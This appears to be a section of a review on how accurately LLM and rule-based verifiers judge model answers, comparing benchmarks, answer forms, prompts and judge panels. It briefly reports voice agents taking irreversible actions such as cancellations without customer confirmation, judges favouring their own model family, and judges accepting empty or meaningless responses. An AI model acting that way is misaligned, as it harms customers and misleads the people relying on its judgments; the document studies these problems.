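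### Why mathematics is harder than chemistry

All 15 verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers in mathematics than in chemistry, probably because recognising that two answers match takes different kinds of work in each subject.

In chemistry, judging whether two answers match depends largely on knowing different names for the same substance. Ethanol can also be written as EtOH or C₂H₅OH, or as CCO or OCC in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule's structure as a line of text. A verifier that has seen these names often enough can match them immediately. Similarly, in biology, a protein sequence may begin MKA in one answer and Met-Lys-Ala in another.

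The equivalent forms of a mathematical expression can't all be listed in advance, so a verifier may have to factorise, apply a trigonometric identity or rearrange an equation to tell that two answers are equal. The xVerify models output only a verdict, so they have to do this without written working. They accepted 54% to 65% of the correct mathematics answers, while the eight verifiers that write out their reasoning accepted 71% to 88%.

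However, the eight verifiers that reason accepted between 74 and 269 of the 637 wrong mathematics answers, while the xVerify models accepted 24 to 45. Part of the reasoning verifiers' higher sensitivity may therefore come from leniency rather than from doing the algebra. Size doesn't explain the results, since Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 74.67% in mathematics, more than ten points below the smaller Qwen3-14B.

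Physics combines algebra with units. A verifier has to recognise that 1 km is 1,000 m and that a newton is a kg·m/s².

Some comparisons require subject knowledge that a verifier may not have. Acetic acid and methyl formate both have the formula C₂H₄O₂, so a matching formula doesn't show that a response has identified the right compound. In a protein, replacing the amino acid lysine with the chemically similar arginine sometimes leaves the structure unchanged. If the task is to propose a sequence that folds into a given shape, both versions may be correct, but a verifier can't determine this by comparing their text.

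### A benchmark on which physics is the hardest subject

The same subject can be easy for verifiers on one benchmark and hard on another. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 responses in each of five fields: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. All 18 verifiers tested on it were least accurate in physics.

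| Accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8% | 55.6% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% |

xVerify-8B scored 55.6% in physics on SCI-VerifyBench, but what appears to be the same model scored 92.58% in physics on the cross-domain VerifyBench. The share of correct responses in VerifyBench doesn't explain the gap, because the model's balanced accuracy on that benchmark was also 92%. SCI-VerifyBench has equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so if that is also true within physics, the model did little better there than random guessing.

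The two benchmarks contain very different physics answers. For SCI-VerifyBench, eight models wrote more than 100,000 responses, and five language models judged them. Zheng and colleagues kept only the responses on which those judges disagreed. They then had at least two experts label each one, and favoured responses on which the experts disagreed with the language models. Cross-domain VerifyBench did not filter responses this way. Its physics answers are mostly correct and probably include many that are easy to match.

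SCI-VerifyBench also includes 150 rewritten reference answers in each field, alongside 350 ordinary responses. Zheng and colleagues had language models rewrite the answers by methods such as factorising, converting units or using another name for a chemical. GPT-5 scored below 50% on rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. If this refers to the 150 in each field, GPT-5 must have judged at least 96% of the ordinary mathematics responses and 85% of the ordinary physics responses correctly, so much of its difficulty with mathematics comes from the rewriting.

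The rewriting explains at most part of the gap between xVerify-8B's scores on the two benchmarks. The model judged 278 physics answers correctly. Even if it misjudged all 150 rewritten answers, it would have been right on only 79% of the ordinary ones, far below its score on the other benchmark. The rest of the gap probably comes from selecting responses on which judges disagreed.

Some of the rewritten answers may also test how strictly a judge treats approximations rather than its mathematical ability. One suggested method replaces sin x with x − x³/6, which is accurate only when x is small, so a careful judge could accept or reject the answer depending on the question. Other examples in the prompts are simply wrong, such as turning the interval [0, 2] into the set {0, 1, 2} or rewriting 80 °C as "ice bath". The experts should have labelled these incorrect, and Zheng and colleagues kept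 only responses on which the experts agreed. Still, the approximations make it hard to know how many of GPT-5's apparent errors are failures to recognise equal expressions.

Zheng and colleagues explain the differences between subjects much as above. They say that mathematics and physics require complicated transformations, while judgments in the other fields are simpler for a model that has the necessary knowledge. Results from their verifier, SCI-Verifier, provide some support for this. They trained it to reason briefly about whether two answers are equivalent, and both versions did better in mathematics than in chemistry, while the other 16 verifiers all did worse in mathematics. However, the training examples came from the same process as the test, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of rewriting.

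The training helped more in some subjects than in others. In chemistry, the larger version of SCI-Verifier scored 80.6%, behind several open models, and gpt-oss-120b beat both versions with 84.2%. These results contradict Zheng and colleagues' claim that SCI-Verifier outperforms current open models in all disciplines. A team that chose SCI-Verifier for its overall score would get a weaker chemistry verifier than some alternatives.

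The prompt can matter as much as the subject. When Zheng and colleagues switched to a prompt based on xVerify's, gpt-oss-20b's overall accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.1%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's fell from 78.2% to 76.7%. An error rate measured in one subject therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with.

### Customer service conversations

Differences between fields can be even larger when there is no reference answer to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 conversations between customers and AI voice agents, about half for a telecom company and half for a retailer. The LLM judges and the three human annotators used the same definitions for each measure.

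One safety measure is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, that the agent took only after the customer explicitly confirmed them. The table gives average scores, and the human column uses the first annotator's scores.

| | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: confirmed irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Retail: confirmed irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
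| Telecom: turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Retail: turn efficiency | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The humans and the judges roughly agreed on how efficiently the agents used their turns, but reached opposite conclusions about safety in telecom. One human annotator found that the agents almost always asked before doing something irreversible, and the other two annotators also gave high scores, between 0.79 and 0.90. Both judges found that the agents usually didn't ask. There was a similar gap on a second safety measure, how consistently the agents asked for confirmation when they needed to.

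The judges were stricter than the humans on safety by Singh and colleagues' own definitions, in which a higher score means safer behaviour. The paper nevertheless describes the humans as stricter and says that the judges recorded fewer "safety events". The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy such an agent, because a judge that misses unsafe actions gives false reassurance, whereas these judges would have raised false alarms if the humans were right.

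Singh and colleagues suggest that the judges had trouble scoring conversations that the agent handed over to a person. For example, handing over is the safe choice when a customer's SIM card is locked, but a judge may treat it as a failure to finish the task. The definition also doesn't specify what score to give when a conversation contains no irreversible action. If the humans gave full marks in such cases and the judges gave none, that alone could produce a large gap between their scores. This ambiguity might affect telecom more, because the telecom conversations were about faults with messaging, service and mobile data, while most of the retail ones were about returns, exchanges and cancellations. However, Singh and colleagues say that irreversible actions were more frequent in telecom.

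Comparing the verdicts on individual conversations would help settle this, but the study compares only averages. Averages also can't show a judge's sensitivity or specificity, and they can hide errors that cancel out. One annotator's retail scores are identical in all three versions of the test, so they add little independent evidence.

Singh and colleagues suggest correcting the judges by rescaling each measure separately. They consider this well supported in retail because human and judge averages correlate across ten measures there, at 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. But one of the ten is a count of conversational turns, with values around 2, while the others mostly lie between 0 and 1. Without the turn count, the correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. A scaling factor from retail also would not work in telecom. In retail, the human score for confirmed actions was 1.36 times GPT-4.1's,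 but applying that factor to GPT-4.1's telecom score gives 0.27, when the human score was 0.99.

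## How verifier accuracy changes with the form of the answer

Even within one subject, a verifier's accuracy depends on the form of the answer, which can mean four things:

- the type of answer the question calls for, such as a number, an equation, a letter from a list of options or a few words of text
- the notation, such as 45° or π/4 for the same angle
- whether the verifier receives only the extracted final answer or the whole response
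- how much the verifier may write before it gives a verdict

The answer type depends on the question, and its notation on the model being tested. The team running the evaluation sets the verifier's input and maximum output length.

### Numbers, expressions, options and text

Reference-based VerifyBench allows a fair comparison of answer types because it has 500 responses of each type, half of them correct. A verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 50% on every type, so differences in the base rate can't explain differences in accuracy between types. The table gives some of the accuracies Yan and colleagues measured.

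| Accuracy | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% |

The rule-based math-verify does little better than chance on text. If it never accepted a wrong answer, its accuracies on this balanced set would imply a sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) of 71% on numbers, 51% on expressions, 10% on multiple choice and 3% on text. If it accepted some wrong answers, these figures would be higher. The weak result on text is unsurprising for a program that compares mathematical expressions, but a team that runs it on a mixed dataset could easily assume that the correct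 answers it rejects are wrong.

Many of the reference answers are worked solutions, which may be part of the problem. One question asks how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of, and its reference answer lists all of them before giving the total. A program has to find the answer in this text as well as in the response.

LLM judges do best on multiple choice, where they usually only have to compare letters. The strongest judge, gpt-oss-120b, misjudged 4 of the 500 multiple-choice responses and 43 of the 500 text responses. Text answers are hardest to judge when many wordings could be right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.3% on text answers that depend on a particular word or phrase, and 85.3% on those where only the meaning matters.

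Differences within a type can be even larger. GPT-4o scored 96.9% on whole numbers and 78.1% on equations. The published percentages imply 62 and 50 correct verdicts out of 64, with 95% confidence intervals of about 89% to 99% and 67% to 86%. GPT-4o is therefore probably worse on equations, but how much worse is uncertain. Smaller gaps between subtypes mean little. For example, Qwen3-32B scored three points higher on numbers in other bases than on angles, a difference of two responses.

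### Judges' errors and annotators' errors

Yan and colleagues attribute many of the judges' errors to a poor understanding of what the question requires. For example, if the solutions of an equation are 1 and −2, judges often reject a correct response that lists −2 first. GPT-4o's accuracy on answers with several values was 87.1%, its lowest for any kind of numerical answer. Judges also reject unsimplified expressions that equal the reference answer, apparently because they compare the text without doing the algebra.

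In all of these examples, a verifier rejected a correct answer. But the results by answer type include only accuracy, so they don't show how often verifiers accepted incorrect answers.

Some of the errors may belong to the annotators. Yan and colleagues publish four examples in which a gpt-oss model disagreed with the human label, including the one about Zoe's apples described earlier. Another is about the eccentricity $e$ of a hyperbola. The reference answer and the response give

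$$e \ge \frac{\sqrt5+1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad e \ge \sqrt{\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}}.$$

Squaring the first bound gives $(3+\sqrt5)/2$, so the two answers are equal. The judge worked this out and appears to have been right to accept the response, although the human label is "incorrect".

In a third example, Greg, Bernhard and Brian are yellow lions, Lily is a lion, and the question asks for Lily's colour. The reference answer is "yellow". The response says Lily may be yellow but the text doesn't say so. The annotators accepted this response, but the judge rejected it. In VerifyBench-Hard, annotators also accepted "No, the context does not provide enough information" as a match for the reference answer "no", although the response seems to be declining to answer. Such a response would be incorrect under the rulings in *CompassVerifier*.

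Judges may therefore be better at grading text than their measured accuracy. If 15 of gpt-oss-120b's 43 apparent errors on text were mistakes or debatable decisions by annotators, its accuracy would be 94.4% instead of 91.4%. Checking this would require relabeling the disputed responses.

### Correct answers in an unexpected notation

Notation causes trouble for rule-based verifiers even in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tests three such verifiers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The responses came from four mathematics datasets and WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science and fields such as finance. The table gives the share of correct answers that each verifier accepted.

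| Sensitivity | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL verifier | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math verifier | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| math-verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The VERL verifier mostly compares strings of characters, while the other two parse the LaTeX code. Parsing helps, but there are still equivalences that the rules miss. In one example, a rule-based verifier rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. In another, the question asked for the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon with $n$ sides cross, and the program failed to recognise that

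$$\binom{n}{4} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}.$$

On every dataset, at least 98% of the answers these programs accepted were correct. Nearly all their errors were therefore rejections of correct answers, which lower a model's score.

GPT-4o supplied the labels for this test, so some of the apparent errors could be GPT-4o's. Two people checked 1,000 of its labels, and their agreement with it averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Occasional label errors could explain a few points of difference between programs, but not a sensitivity of 47%.

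Rule-based verifiers also missed more correct answers when the responses came from stronger models. The researchers suggest this happens because only strong models can solve the problems with complicated answers, which rules handle badly. These misses make progress between models look smaller than it is. Suppose an old model gets 50% of questions right and a new one 80%, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers. If it accepts 98% of the old model's right answers and 88% of the new one's, the scores are 49% and 70%, and a gain of 30 points looks like 21.

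Two models of equal ability can get different scores if they write their answers in different notation. Suppose both get 80% of questions right, but one writes 30% of its right answers as decimals that the verifier can't match to fractions. That model scores 56%, while the other scores 80%. Calibrating the verifier by subject would not help, since both models answered the same questions.

Sending the answers that rules reject to a language model recovers many of the correct ones. On Skywork-OR1, math-verify alone accepted 88% of the correct answers. Adding general-verifier, a small specialised verifier, raised this to 98%, while the share of accepted answers that were right fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. A small language model alone can do worse than rules. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted only 78% of the correct answers in the Math dataset, apparently because it reasoned excessively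 about simple comparisons. Combining it with math-verify raised this to 98%.

Code raises a similar problem. The usual verifier for code is a set of tests that run the program and check its output. A test that requires an exact error message, for example, will reject a program that handles the error properly but prints a differently worded message.

### Formulas, matrices and long lists

The answers in most of these datasets are fairly short. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They compared math-verify with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and had people label 168 answers on which the two disagreed. The human label matched o3's verdict in 158 cases (94%) and math-verify's in ten. These 168 answers make up Principia VerifyBench,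 which is unrelated to the other two VerifyBenches.

The 94% is o3's accuracy only on answers where it disagreed with math-verify, and one verifier was right and the other wrong on each. It isn't o3's overall accuracy, because the benchmark leaves out every answer on which both made the same mistake. The result does show which of the two is better. If they disagreed on 20% of all answers and these 168 were typical of the disagreements, o3's overall accuracy would be about 18 points higher than math-verify's, but both could still be low.

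Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering, so that models had to write out their answers, and used o3 as the judge. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. They conclude that models use the options as a shortcut. This is plausible, but removing the options also makes scoring harder, because the judge has to compare expressions instead of letters. Wrongly rejecting 9% of o3's correct answers would be enough to explain its drop. For Qwen3-235B, the judge would have to reject 20% of correct answers, which seems unlikely. The paper also reports the two lower scores as results for its whole benchmark, which includes questions from three other sources, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

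On VerifierBench, GPT-4.1 was 68.6% accurate on formulas but rejected most of the correct ones. The CompassVerifier team asked each judge for a verdict without written reasoning. GPT-4.1's accuracy and F1 score together imply that it accepted only about 16 correct formulas. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86, so there were at least that many, and GPT-4.1 rejected more than four in five. These cases were unusually hard, since annotators only labelled responses on which other judges had disagreed. Even so, a judge with this error rate would give a very misleading score to a model that answers mainly in formulas.

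CompassVerifier's advantage may come partly from its training. The team had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each reference answer in up to three other ways, such as rearranging an expression or turning a fraction into a decimal, and checked the results with algebra software. Adding these examples raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 84.0% to 86.7%. Adding training on common judging errors raised it to 87.5%.

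Long sequences are also difficult to verify because a judge has to check the whole list to notice a missing item. For a word-sorting question in VerifyBench-Hard, one response lists 17 of the 19 words in the correct order but leaves out "cortex" and "foot".

*CompassVerifier* describes sequences as a particular weakness of other verifiers, based on F1 scores below 40% for models of similar size. These scores are low partly because few sequences are correct. The published figures imply 10% to 15%, compared with roughly 60% of multiple-choice responses. A judge that accepted every response would get an F1 score of about 22% on sequences and 76% on multiple choice, so scores for different answer types aren't directly comparable.

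xVerify-8B is still weak at judging sequences. It scored 88.3% on them but accepted only about 15 of at least 47 correct ones. At least 85% of the sequences are wrong, so it could have scored about as well by rejecting all of them.

### Results on VerifyBench-Hard

VerifyBench-Hard is the set of responses on which five judges had split three to two. A verifier that rejected all of them would score 70.9%. Of the 21 general-purpose models that Yan and colleagues tested as judges, 12 scored lower than that and Qwen3-8B scored the same.

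The highest accuracy in the paper's table is 87.9%, for both gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B. The paper's text gives the highest accuracy as 72.4%, which the table lists for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft with fewer models. Anyone who relied on it would think that judges were barely more accurate than rejecting every answer.

| Accuracy | Reference-based VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
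|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

On the hard set, math-verify is more accurate than GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, although it is nearly 30 points behind them on the standard set. It probably does well because it rejects most answers. It could reach 76.0% accuracy by rejecting all the wrong responses and accepting only 51 of the 291 correct ones. Strict verifiers score better when few responses are correct, which may also help the specialised verifiers. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, beats Qwen3-32B on the hard set but is 13 points behind it on the standard set.

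Qwen3-32B has a further disadvantage because it was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the set. *CompassVerifier* gives some evidence of how much this matters. It tested models on VerifyBench-Hard with the benchmark's own prompt, which asks for an analysis before the verdict, and with a prompt that asks for the verdict alone. Qwen2.5-72B, another of the five judges, scored about 15 points higher with the second prompt, while three models outside the panel gained only 3 to 7 points. One explanation is that the set selected responses that were difficult for Qwen2.5-72B with a particular prompt, so changing the prompt removed part of its disadvantage.

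Multiple-choice responses make up 43% of the hard set, even though judges do best on this type in the standard set. Expressions make up less than 9% (88 responses). These shares depend on which answers the five judges disagreed about, so they don't show which types are hardest.

### Judging without a reference answer

All the results so far are for verifiers that receive a reference answer. Yan and colleagues also removed the reference answer from the prompt, so the judges had to determine whether a response was right without a reference.

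| Accuracy | With reference answer | Without reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |

Qwen3-32B made five times as many errors without the reference answer. The ranking of the judges changed too. Qwen3-8B had been almost 11 points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, but without the reference answer they were nearly level. Comparing an answer with a reference and working out whether it is right are different skills, so a judge's error rates with a reference answer are a poor predictor of its error rates without one.

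Removing the reference answer also changes which answer types are difficult. Yan and colleagues tested reward models, which score responses without a reference answer, by checking whether they scored the correct response to each question higher than the wrong one. The best model did so on 83.6% of the questions with numerical answers and 73.6% of the multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice answers are easy to judge when the prompt includes the correct letter, but without it the judge has to solve the problem.

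At least one question in VerifyBench-Hard, on the second derivative of cos x − sin x at π/6, seems to have a wrong reference answer. The response gives (1 − √3)/2, which is right, but it is labeled "incorrect", so a judge that solved the problem itself would lose a point.

### Extracted answers and full responses

Cross-domain VerifyBench makes it possible to study how the presentation of an answer affects a verifier. Li and colleagues tested verifiers in four settings:

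| | Verdict of up to 8 tokens | Verdict of up to 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer | Compare two short answers and decide at once | Compare two short answers, with room for written reasoning |
| Full response | Find the answer in a long text and decide at once | Find the answer in a long text, with room for written reasoning |

The verifier also received the question and the reference answer in every setting. QwQ-32B was instructed to put its final answer in a box, and a program extracted the answer by copying the contents of the last box in the response.

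Extraction spares the verifier thousands of tokens of reasoning and abandoned attempts, but it can remove necessary information. If a response to a three-part question puts each answer in its own box, the program would keep only the last one. Extraction can also hide mistakes. Under the VerifierBench rulings, a response is wrong if it picks the right option but follows it with unrelated option text, and a verifier that receives only the letter can't detect this.

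When giving short verdicts, the specialised verifier xVerify-9B-C was slightly more accurate overall on full responses (91.0%) than on extracted answers (89.1%), a difference of about 60 correct verdicts on roughly 3,240 answers. Judging by the subject scores, most of the gain was in mathematics, where accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%, and physics, where it rose from 91.8% to 93.8%. Accuracy in chemistry hardly changed. One possible reason is that mathematics and physics responses more often define a symbol or state a unit outside the boxed answer.

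Another specialised verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted fewer correct answers when it received the full response instead of the extracted answer. With up to 4,000 tokens for its verdict, its sensitivity was 86.4% on full responses and 94.0% on extracted answers. This small model may have trouble identifying the final answer in a long text. It may also have accepted extracted answers more readily whether or not they were correct. Its specificity would show this, but Li and colleagues discuss only its sensitivity in that setting.

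*From Accuracy to Robustness* shows that some judges accept responses with no content, such as a single bracket or a string of meaningless text.

### Room to reason

Eight of the 15 verifiers produced no valid verdicts on full responses when limited to eight tokens. These were the models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, including the Qwen3 models mentioned earlier. One of them, Qwen3-14B, was the most accurate verifier overall when allowed up to 4,000 tokens.

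A team can easily mistake such a failure for a poor but working judge if its scoring software counts missing verdicts as rejections. Most of the mathematics answers are wrong, so a model that never reaches a verdict would score 63.8% on them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which did give verdicts when it had 4,000 tokens, scored 64.7%. Counting missing verdicts separately prevents this mistake.

A higher token limit makes little difference to a verifier that outputs its verdict directly. xVerify-9B-C's overall accuracy on full responses was 90.96% with a limit of eight tokens and 90.86% with a limit of 4,000, a difference of about three answers.

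Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also gives its verdict directly, but its published sensitivity in mathematics falls by almost half. The first two rows below are published results for full responses, and the others are calculated from the counts of correct and wrong answers worked out in the previous section.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | Up to 8 tokens | Up to 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 77.9% |
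| Sensitivity | 92% | 48% |
| Specificity | 70% | 95% |
| Share of answers accepted | 52% | 20% |

The true share of correct answers was 36%. If these figures are right, changing a technical setting made a lenient judge strict and lowered the model's score from 52% to 20%, but the judge's accuracy stayed almost the same, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change.

The figures need replication before anyone relies on them. As explained in the previous section, their two source tables contain swapped results for another model, and the eight-token sensitivity for this one is probably wrong too. The larger Qwen2.5 models show similar jumps in both directions. In mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model's sensitivity falls from 91% to 59% with the higher limit, while in chemistry the 32-billion-parameter model's rises from 62% to 97%, yet accuracy changes by less than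 half a point in each case. An error in the tables seems more likely than several large changes in behaviour that all barely affect accuracy. Running one of these models on the same 999 mathematics answers at both limits, and publishing all four outcome counts, would settle the question.

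## What makes a verifier independent

A team can measure a verifier's error rates in every subject and for every answer form and still be misled by them. For example, it may have used the same labels to write the judge's prompt, or trained the evaluated model to satisfy the judge. An independent verifier meets four conditions:

- Separate labels: the human labels that measure the judge's error rates played no part in tuning its prompt.
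- Separate errors: the judge doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates.
- Separate training: nobody used the verifier as the reward when training the evaluated model.
- No stake: the people who label the responses and report the results don't gain from a particular score.

A verifier can meet any three of these conditions and still give misleading results because it fails the other one.

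### Labels that played no part in tuning the judge

A judge looks more accurate than it is on the labels that a team used to tune its prompt. One reason is that the team picks the prompt with the best score, and that score is partly luck. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable responses, and every prompt has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best prompt will on average appear to be about 85% accurate. In practice, different prompts share many errors, so the inflation is smaller.

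The inflated figures then distort the corrected score. If the evaluated model is right 90% of the time and the judge's true error rates are 20%, the judge accepts 74% of the model's answers. Correcting for error rates of 15% instead gives an accuracy of 84%, six points too low. This happens even if the judge has nothing in common with the evaluated model and disinterested experts supplied every label.

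The solution is to keep some labels out of the tuning. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, work out how to divide labels when a team combines several judges. They use one part to propose candidate panels, another to fit the rule that turns the judges' verdicts into a prediction, and a third to choose among the fitted candidates. They suggest starting with a 1:2:1 ratio, which would split 200 labels into 50, 100 and 50.

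The possible loss from choosing a lucky winner grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{n_V}},$$

where $C$ is the number of candidates and $n_V$ the number of labels used to choose among them. Doubling the candidates from 21 to 42 raises this by only 11%, while halving the labels raises it by 41%. A team can therefore afford to try many prompts if it has enough labels for the choice. Those labels still flatter the winner, so Zhu and colleagues measured its final performance on yet another set.

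### Errors shared with the evaluated model

A judge that shares misconceptions with the model it evaluates will accept some of that model's wrong answers. Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. When a judge favours answers it wrote itself, researchers call this self-preference.

Self-preference is easy to overstate, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. This comparison is needed because a judge that can't solve a problem will often miss a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

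*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tested ten recent models, shows why such controls are needed. In the raw averages, Kimi K2.6 scored its own text 1.09 points higher than other models' text and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

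There is better evidence that judges favour related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge assessed its own answers. A candidate received one point for a win, and half a point if the judge declared a tie or its verdict changed with the order.

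All four families' answers received extra support from their own judge, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points out of 100 and averaging 6.7. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460, a gap of 16 points. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544, so the Qwen judge's extra support was about 7.6 points. The Yi judge also added 7.6 points, even though it scored Yi's answers about the same as the other families'. It gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other judges gave them 0.421.

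Two people who did not know which model wrote each answer also compared 400 pairs. Adjusting for their preferences left the judges' preference for their own model family essentially unchanged, which suggests that the favoured answers weren't simply better. But the two people agreed on only 266 pairs, so small differences in quality could remain. Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although the adjustment can't establish a cause.

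These judges chose between chat answers. A judge that compares a final answer with a reference relies less on taste, so the preference may be smaller. Shared misconceptions are still a risk when there is no reference.

Human labels on the evaluated model's own responses expose errors the judge shares with that model, because each one shows up as a mistake by the judge. A team can use these labels to correct the model's total score, even if the judge is closely related to the model. It can't correct for shared errors if it uses raw verdicts or error rates measured on another model's responses, even with fresh labels and disinterested labellers.

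### Why nine judges can count as two

Teams often add more judges hoping that their mistakes will cancel out, which works only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of yes/no items. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong on only about 2% of items.

Now suppose that on 390 of 1,000 items, all nine judges react to the same feature of the response and give the same verdict, which is wrong on 78 of them. On the other 610 items they err independently, and the majority is wrong on about 12. The panel therefore makes about 90 mistakes instead of 20. Three independent judges of the same quality would make about 104, so the nine do only slightly better.

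A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In the example the correlation is 0.39, and nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. This means that the average of the nine verdicts varies as much as the average of about two independent ones. However many judges with this correlation a team adds, it can't get beyond about 2.6 votes.

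*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured almost exactly this correlation, 0.391, among nine models from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94% for the majority vote.

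All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them, which averaged about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated one.

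Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge's "error" could mean agreeing with a sizeable minority of people. Ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation between judges, though, because the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. They provided 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Kohli did not test comparison with a reference answer, where the correlation could be lower.

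Larger panels also need more human labels. Seven yes/no judges can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, and a team needs enough labelled examples of each combination to learn what it means. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with simpler rules, such as a weighted average of the verdicts. The simpler rules made more accurate predictions in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11. When labels are limited, one good judge or a small panel is a sensible starting point.

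### A verifier used as the training reward

Yan and colleagues tested whether accuracy on reference-based VerifyBench predicts how useful a verifier is in training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on the mathematics questions in DeepMath-103K, using a different verifier to supply the reward in each experiment. The verifiers were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (61% accurate on the benchmark), math-verify (67%), Qwen3-1.7B (81%), Qwen3-4B (92%) and gpt-oss-20b (95%). Every ten training steps, they tested the model on three other sets of mathematics questions and averaged the results over eight answers per question.

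The two most accurate verifiers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, produced significant gains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in what appears to be the same experiment, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was at the start, and those with 92% or more improved it.

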